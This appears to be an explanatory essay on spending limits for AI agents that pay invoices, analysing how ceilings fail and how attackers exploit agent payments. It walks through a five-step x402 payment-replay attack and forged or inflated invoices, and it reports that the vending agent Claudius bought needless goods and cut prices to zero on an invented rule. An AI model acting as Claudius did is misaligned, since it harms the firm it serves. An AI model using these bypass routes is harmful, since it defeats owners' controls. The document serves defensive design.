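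If a merchant doesn't capture a purchase, Stripe eventually releases the hold and returns the money to the firm's balance, but the merchant may still capture the purchase later. If the running total drops when the hold expires, the agent can spend the same budget twice. The server can avoid this by counting the purchase until the merchant can no longer collect, though a cancelled hotel booking could then take up part of a monthly budget for 31 days.

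When Stripe doesn't respond in time, the card network may decide in its place, and it can approve a purchase that Stripe declined. Stripe then holds no money for the purchase, but the merchant may still collect payment. Some customers can choose in advance how the network decides. Telling it to decline prevents these approvals, but the firm's agents then can't buy anything by card while Stripe is down.

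Stripe tries to match each refund to the original purchase, but calls this "an inexact science" and may pick an unrelated purchase. If the server subtracts refunds from the running total, a $180 refund for something the agent bought in June could let it spend $1,180 on one day in September under a $1,000 daily limit. It's safer to ignore refunds when calculating the total, though the agent would then have less budget left after returning a faulty printer, and someone might have to approve the replacement.

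For a foreign purchase, the amount in the card's currency isn't final until capture. If an agent books a €170 hotel room when a euro costs $1.16, the server compares $197.20 with the $200 ceiling and accepts. If the euro has risen to $1.19 when the hotel collects, the firm pays $202.30. A margin of a few per cent would cover most such changes, but the server would then refuse some purchases just below the ceiling.

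Some later charges do go through the check. When a hotel adds $20 of room service to a $100 hold, Stripe asks the firm's server to approve the extra $20. The server should compare the new total of $120 with the per-transfer ceiling. If it checked only the size of each increase, a merchant could exceed the ceiling through a series of small ones.

### Alerts, soft caps and hard ceilings

A product's "limit" can be an alert, which only sends a message; a soft cap, which blocks the next payment once spending has passed the limit; or a hard ceiling, which refuses any payment that would exceed it.

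GitHub's session limit for its Copilot coding agent is a soft cap. According to GitHub, the software checks usage after each model call returns, so a single response can exceed the limit before the software blocks the next call. For example, if the limit is 30 credits and a session has used 29, a call that uses 5 more brings the total to 34.

If a server checks the invoice agent's $1,000 limit only after each payment, the total stays below $1,200, because it was below $1,000 before the last payment and the per-transfer ceiling is $200. If k payments can go out at once, the bound becomes $1,000 + k × $200. Without a per-transfer ceiling, the last payment could empty the account.

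Khan tested five existing ways of limiting an agent's spending on model usage. Some limited the number of steps, and others added up costs after each call. All five exceeded a two-cent budget in all 30 runs. His own software, which reserves the estimated cost before each call, never exceeded the budget, but its default setting reserved four to six times what the calls cost.

That is a reasonable argument for soft caps on model usage, where nobody knows the price of a response in advance, but it doesn't apply to an invoice or a fixed-price purchase. The server has the amount before it sends the payment, so it can enforce a hard ceiling without extra work.

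Software may also fail to enforce a limit a customer has set. Version 0.0.3 of *Concordat*, the library that once accepted negative amounts, also let agents continue after using up their dollar budget. The next version fixed this, but it still counts only the dollar amounts the application reports, because the library has no data on what models cost.

A firm can test for most of these faults with a few dollars. It could set a $5 ceiling and make two $3 payments, one after the other. A hard ceiling blocks the second payment, while a soft cap allows it. After resetting the total, the firm could send both payments at the same moment to check for a race condition, repeating the test many times because the fault may appear only occasionally.

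### Payments that never reach the check

Even a correct total can't limit payments that bypass the server. The most common cause is probably a second credential, like the stray Coinbase key described earlier. Nandi and colleagues say that payments made with any credential must go through the service, but they leave each firm to ensure this. In an early prototype of theirs, the program that requested payments ran under the same user account as the payment service, so it could have read the service's key and used it to bypass the service.

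The service's own records can't reveal a payment that bypasses it. In one simulation, the service's records were identical in two runs, although 200 cents left the account in one and 300 in the other. Signed reports from the agent wouldn't help either, because a signature shows who wrote a report but not whether the report is complete.

The firm therefore has to remove spare credentials and run the agent under a separate user account or on a separate machine, then verify both whenever someone changes the set-up. It should also regularly compare the payment record with the bank's statement. This is easiest if the agent has its own bank account, since any payment from it that is missing from the record must have bypassed the check. Somebody has to do this comparison, and it finds such a payment only after the money has left.

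An agent limited to $1,000 a day in transfers can spend more if it also has a company card. If one provider handles both, a limit on the whole account would cover them together, but the agent's spending could then block purchases by the firm's staff. If there are two providers, neither one's limit would count payments made through the other. The firm could split the $1,000 into $700 for transfers and $300 for the card, but the invoice agent's transfers average $900 a day, so it would fall behind. Taking the card away is simpler, provided that all the suppliers accept transfers.

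**Earlier allowances.** Before the limit existed, someone may also have given a spender an allowance to collect tokens. Circle warns that its spending policies check only requests sent through Circle and don't cancel existing allowances, which a spender can use without those checks.

Suppose that in March a firm let an exchange's contract collect up to 5,000 USDC from its wallet, and in June it set a limit of 100 USDC a month. An attacker who takes over the contract in July can still collect whatever remains of the 5,000, up to the wallet's balance.

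Allowances granted under the limit can also add up, because a spender may wait to collect. An agent that approves 100 USDC for a different spender each month stays within its monthly limit. If none of them collects for a year, the twelve spenders could then take 1,200 USDC on the same day.

The firm can fix this by resetting old allowances to zero before relying on a limit, and by approving only the amount each purchase needs. Each reset or new approval is a separate transaction, which takes time and usually costs a fee. The firm should reset the old allowances before it removes the USDC contract from its allowlist, since Circle would presumably block the resets too after that.

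Some x402 sellers also accept a signed permission that covers many small charges. Ling and colleagues found that such a permission doesn't identify the individual calls it pays for. Anyone who intercepts a $1.00 permission for a service that costs a cent per call can use it to pay for up to 99 of their own calls, and the attack worked in all ten trials. The buyer can't lose more than the dollar, but the wallet never checks the thief's calls because it approved the whole amount when it signed. A buyer can reduce the loss by signing smaller permissions that expire sooner, but then has to sign more often.

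## How much harm fits under a ceiling that holds

Assume that the firm has fixed all of these faults, so every payment goes through the check, the running total is right, and the agent can't change the ceiling. The invoice agent then can't send more than $1,000 in a day or $20,000 in a month, but some or all of that money may still go to the wrong people or buy nothing.

How much a fraudster can take depends on whether the false payments go out before or after the real ones. An ordinary day's invoices come to $900, which leaves him $100. If his invoices arrive first, he can have the full $1,000, and the server refuses the honest invoices instead. Over a month of 22 working days, the amounts are:

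| False payments | Lost in a day | Lost in a month | Real bills unpaid at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the invoices, on two days only | $100 | $200 | None |
| After the invoices, every day | $100 | $2,000 | $1,800 |
| Before the invoices, every day | $1,000 | $20,000 | $19,800 |

The monthly ceiling leaves only $200 beyond the legitimate invoices. If the fraud continues at $100 a day, the month's budget runs out after 20 working days, and the agent can't pay the invoices for the last two days. In the worst case, the firm loses $20,000 and still owes its suppliers $19,800.

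The agent's key can pay only suppliers on its allowlist, so only a listed supplier, or someone who has taken over a supplier's bank account, could collect this money. Anyone else with the key could only send suppliers money they weren't owed, and the firm would have to ask for it back.

### Permitted payments that add up

The $200 per-transfer ceiling blocks a false bill for $750 but allows four instalments of $187.50. Splitting the bill therefore removes most of the protection that this ceiling gives against a large false bill. The daily ceiling still stops the fraudster from taking more than $1,000 a day.

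*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, explains that rules for single transactions judge each one when the agent submits it, so a series of permitted transactions can exceed what the user intended through repetition, splitting or timing. Colluding agents can also divide the payments so that each agent stays within its own rules.

The survey's own classification of rules includes limits on cumulative spending, so its further claim that existing rules don't capture such spending is too broad. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a $500 daily limit and found that checking each transfer alone often missed split payments, while checking the total stopped them.

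A spending total still doesn't show how one payment relates to another, which is why InfoQ calls Cloudflare's planned controls "a budget rather than a policy". A firm might want its agent to check a vendor against an approved catalogue before paying, or to get approval before the first purchase from a new merchant. According to InfoQ, providers leave the customer's application to combine limits into rules like these.

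That means more work for the customer, and an agent that can edit the application can also edit the rule. However, some of these rules are available on a provider's server, such as Fireblocks' requirement that administrators approve each new address.

### The right payee and the wrong purchase

A supplier can cheat the firm without attacking the agent. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detecting fraud against agents that spend money, gives the example of a seller with the correct web and payment addresses. The seller delivers a real service but charges 30% more than its listed price.

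If the paper merchant did this with a weekly $75 invoice, each bill would come to $97.50, less than half the per-transfer ceiling. The day's total would rise only from $900 to $922.50. The server would refuse nothing, and the firm would lose $22.50 a week, or $1,170 a year.

The ceiling is more useful if many suppliers overcharge at once. Adding 30% to four average invoices brings the day's total to $990. Overcharging on a fifth would bring it to $1,012.50, so the server would refuse the last invoice of the day. Somebody might then investigate, although the refused invoice could be one that wasn't inflated.

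An agent may also buy the wrong thing from an honest seller. The AI Incident Database reproduces a Wall Street Journal report on Claudius, an agent that ran a vending machine in the newspaper's office. Claudius approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine. They all arrived, and it gave them away. It lost more than $1,000 overall.

Part of that loss was income the agent gave up. A member of staff cited an invented company rule and demanded that the agent stop charging for goods, and it cut every price to zero. A spending ceiling doesn't limit lost income, so a firm whose agent sets prices or grants discounts needs separate limits on those.

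Ling and colleagues explain that when an agent signs an x402 payment, the signature covers the amount and the payee but not the resource being bought. They mainly show how buyers can use this to pay for one item and take another at the same price. But a buyer who receives the wrong set of records also can't prove from the signature alone which set it ordered.

### Paying for nothing

The invoice agent can also pay for paper that never arrives. Zhang and colleagues point out that blockchain payment systems treat a successful transfer as the end of the transaction, even though the transfer doesn't show that the seller delivered anything. Any record of the service is kept off the blockchain, often in the seller's own logs.

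A buyer can lose money this way even when the seller is honest. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, demonstrated an attack in which the buyer pays and the seller's server then turns the buyer away:

1. The agent signs a payment and sends it to the seller with its request.
2. An attacker who can read the request on its way, for example at a proxy that decrypts web traffic, copies the signed payment.
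3. The attacker submits it to the blockchain before the seller's facilitator does, and the blockchain transfers the money.
4. The facilitator submits the same payment, which the blockchain rejects as already used.
5. The seller's server concludes that nobody has paid and answers "Payment Required".

The attack worked against a live server on a test network, where tokens have no real value, and cost the buyer 0.0001 test USDC. The test shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it happens. The attacker can't redirect the money, because the signature fixes the payee, and also has to pay a network fee, typically about a cent. The motive would therefore have to be sabotage.

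Retries could make the loss much larger. "Payment Required" is also the normal answer to a first request, so an agent might sign another payment. At the average x402 payment of about 30 cents, an attacker who intercepted each attempt could use up 33 payments from a $10 budget, for about 33 cents in fees. The researchers didn't test whether agents retry this way.

They propose that the signature should also name the facilitator, and that the blockchain should reject the payment if anyone else submits it. One of x402's contracts for charging up to a maximum already does this, but the corresponding contract for exact amounts didn't when they examined it.

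That fix doesn't help against a seller who takes the money and delivers nothing, a case the study excludes. A bad seller can also attract agents easily. In the same study, agents chose a single listing with carefully written text about 70% of the time.

Some designs make payment depend on delivery. Zhang and colleagues describe A402, a proposed protocol that completes a payment only when the seller releases secrets produced by running the service. It might suit purchases of data or computing time, though it wouldn't show whether the data was any good.

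It also wouldn't help the invoice agent, because no protocol can verify that a box of paper has arrived. The firm could have someone in the storeroom record each delivery, and have the server refuse payment until that record exists. The agent must not be able to create the record itself. Payments to suppliers who demand money in advance would still need some other limit.

### A budget with nothing left for real bills

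An attacker can harm the firm without receiving any of its money. If he gets the agent to spend the full $1,000 daily limit by ten in the morning, the server rejects the payments for all twelve of that day's invoices. Late fees of $25 each add $300 to the loss. A supplier might also stop delivering, which could cost far more.

Uddin and colleagues' version of the spending proof shows only that the budget limits spending in each window, but they conclude that it limits the "monetary damage." In this example, the firm spends $1,000 and loses $1,300 even though the ceiling works as intended.

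*Persistent Billable State* (2026) measured a similar attack on the cost of running an agent. Attacked sessions ran up language-model charges of up to $3.404, or 136 times the $0.025 charged for the most expensive normal session. The researchers set a cut-off at $0.10, which 51 of the 69 attacked sessions passed. None of the nine normal sessions reached it, but nine is a small sample on which to base a limit. These are small charges for using a model rather than invoices, but an attacker could repeat the attack across many sessions.

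Card payments can make this kind of sabotage even easier. Five hotel bookings with $200 holds would use up the whole $1,000, even if the hotels never collected. The server should keep counting such holds, but this means an attacker can block the agent from spending for days.

The daily ceiling gives some protection because a thief would need 20 days to use up the month's $20,000 budget. With only a monthly ceiling, he could do it on the first morning with 100 payments of $200. The daily ceiling also means the agent could resume paying bills the morning after the firm stopped him.

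The firm also needs another way to pay urgent bills, such as having an employee pay them by hand from the main account. Raising the agent's ceiling during an attack would be a mistake, since the attacker could spend the increase too.

### Ten keys

If the firm opens nine more offices and gives each its own invoice agent, the ten keys, each with a $1,000 daily ceiling, can together send $10,000 a day. That would empty the $60,000 account in six days.

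A fault in one agent may well affect the others. If all ten use the same model and software, a forged invoice that fools one has a good chance of fooling the rest. A supplier that overcharges one office may also overcharge the other nine.

A shared ceiling would limit the combined loss, but how much it helps depends on what the agents need to spend:

- **Ten agents share the original twelve invoices.** They still need only $900 a day between them. A shared ceiling of $1,000 cuts the exposure from $10,000 a day to $1,000.
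- **Each agent pays its own $900 of invoices.** They need $9,000 a day, so the shared ceiling can't be much lower than the ten separate ones.

Sharing a ceiling still helps somewhat in the second case, because a busy day at one office often coincides with a quiet day at another. Under the earlier assumptions about how invoices vary, each agent would reach a ceiling of about $1,220 only one day in a hundred. Ten such ceilings add up to $12,200. If the offices' totals vary independently, the agents would reach a shared ceiling of about $10,020 just as rarely, and that ceiling is 18% lower.

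The firm should keep the ceiling on each key as well. With only the shared ceiling, a single stolen key could send the whole $10,020, and one agent stuck in a loop could stop the other nine from paying anything.

Cloudflare's planned wallets would combine the two. In Papper's example, the owner of an Account Wallet gives each employee a Virtual Wallet with $100 a week for AI services. If ten employees had such wallets and the Account Wallet held $600, they could spend at most $600 between them until someone added more.

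Wang acknowledges that his checks run separately for each agent, so they can't detect a deal between a compromised buying agent and a compromised selling agent. A shared ceiling would cap the buyers' combined loss, but it wouldn't reveal the collusion, because every payment before the limit would still look normal.

### Ways to reduce the loss

**Ceilings for each payee** are probably the most useful addition for the invoice agent. If the paper merchant sends four invoices of $75 a month, the firm could limit payments to it to $330 a month. If the merchant charged 30% above the agreed price, three invoices would come to $292.50, and the server would refuse the fourth. A merchant that added only 10% would stay within the limit but gain $30 a month. Anyone who took over the merchant's bank account could collect at most $330 a month, compared with $20,000 under the key's ceiling.

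Suppliers with irregular bills need looser limits, and somebody has to keep all the limits up to date. The payee ceilings would also add up to more than the firm spends in a month, so the firm would still need the overall ceiling.

**Alerts** can catch payments that are unusual but within the limits. Stantchev plans a check that flags sellers with odd pricing histories or newly registered web addresses before the agent pays them. It wasn't part of the released software and would presumably miss a long-established supplier that had always overcharged. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems should consider how much an agent has spent, how often and with whom, and tighten its permissions when this pattern changes.

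False alarms limit how sensitive such a check can be. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest invoices, the firm gets about 13 false alarms a month. If the firm also receives one false bill a month and the detector catches 80% of false bills, only about one alarm in 17 is real. Staff might soon start to dismiss the alarms. For this reason, *Agentic Commerce Bench* aims to report how many false alarms come with a given level of detection. Firms can also use its software to test an agent against simulated sellers that overcharge, before the agent has any money to spend.

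Cloudflare plans to let a person review unexpectedly fast spending, according to Papper. That should work better against theft than against overcharging. Five payments of $200 in a minute are easy to notice, but the day's budget would be gone before anyone saw the alert. If the server allowed only one payment every ten minutes, the same theft would take 40 minutes, and somebody could revoke the key before it finished. The invoice agent's twelve payments would take 110 minutes under the same limit, which is hardly a problem for bills due that day.

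**Faster detection** reduces the loss because a thief can spend up to the ceiling again in each new period. If an employee compares payments with orders and deliveries every evening, a theft can cost about one day's limit of $1,000. A weekly comparison allows up to $7,000 if the key works at weekends, and a monthly one allows the full $20,000. A small overcharge can continue for years if nobody compares the invoices with the agreed prices.

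### When a known maximum loss is enough

Supporters of ceilings can accept nearly all of this. They claim only that a firm with a ceiling knows in advance how much it can lose and can decide whether to take that risk, not that the ceiling prevents fraud. Papper argues that an owner can worry less about an agent with $10 than about one with $1,000, and that $10 is plenty for trying services that cost a few cents each.

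The argument is convincing for that agent. If every service it tries is worthless, the owner loses $10. No bills depend on the rest of the budget, and the owner can see the results before deciding whether to put in another $10.

The invoice agent is a harder case because its ceiling must cover the firm's real bills. Whether the risk is worth taking also depends on what the firm gains. If the agent saves five minutes of staff time on each of 264 invoices a month, at $30 an hour, it saves $660 a month. A one-day loss of $1,000 would cancel about six weeks of savings, while a loss of $20,000 would cancel two and a half years of them and take a third of the money in the account.

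Some harm doesn't depend on the amount. Zhang and colleagues warn that agents may make technically valid payments to parties that sanctions or other rules forbid them to pay. A $75 payment of that kind could bring a fine many times larger, so the firm has to screen payees however low the ceiling is.

Insurance may cover part of the loss, but an insurer can't set a fair premium from the maximum loss alone. It also has to estimate how often losses occur, and agents that pay bills are so new that there can't be much data on that.

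The policy also has to cover the right losses. The scheme by Hua and colleagues pays only for broken promises, and a $75 payment to an approved supplier for paper that never arrived breaks neither a promise to pay only approved merchants nor a promise to stay below a cap. A promise never to pay without a delivery record would fit the invoice agent better. The scheme also pays a preset sum for each broken promise, at most once per session, so the payout may not match the loss.

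The firm could therefore reasonably accept a maximum loss of $1,000 a day if somebody checks the payments every evening and can pay urgent bills by hand. Without those checks, it would risk losing $20,000 a month to save $660.
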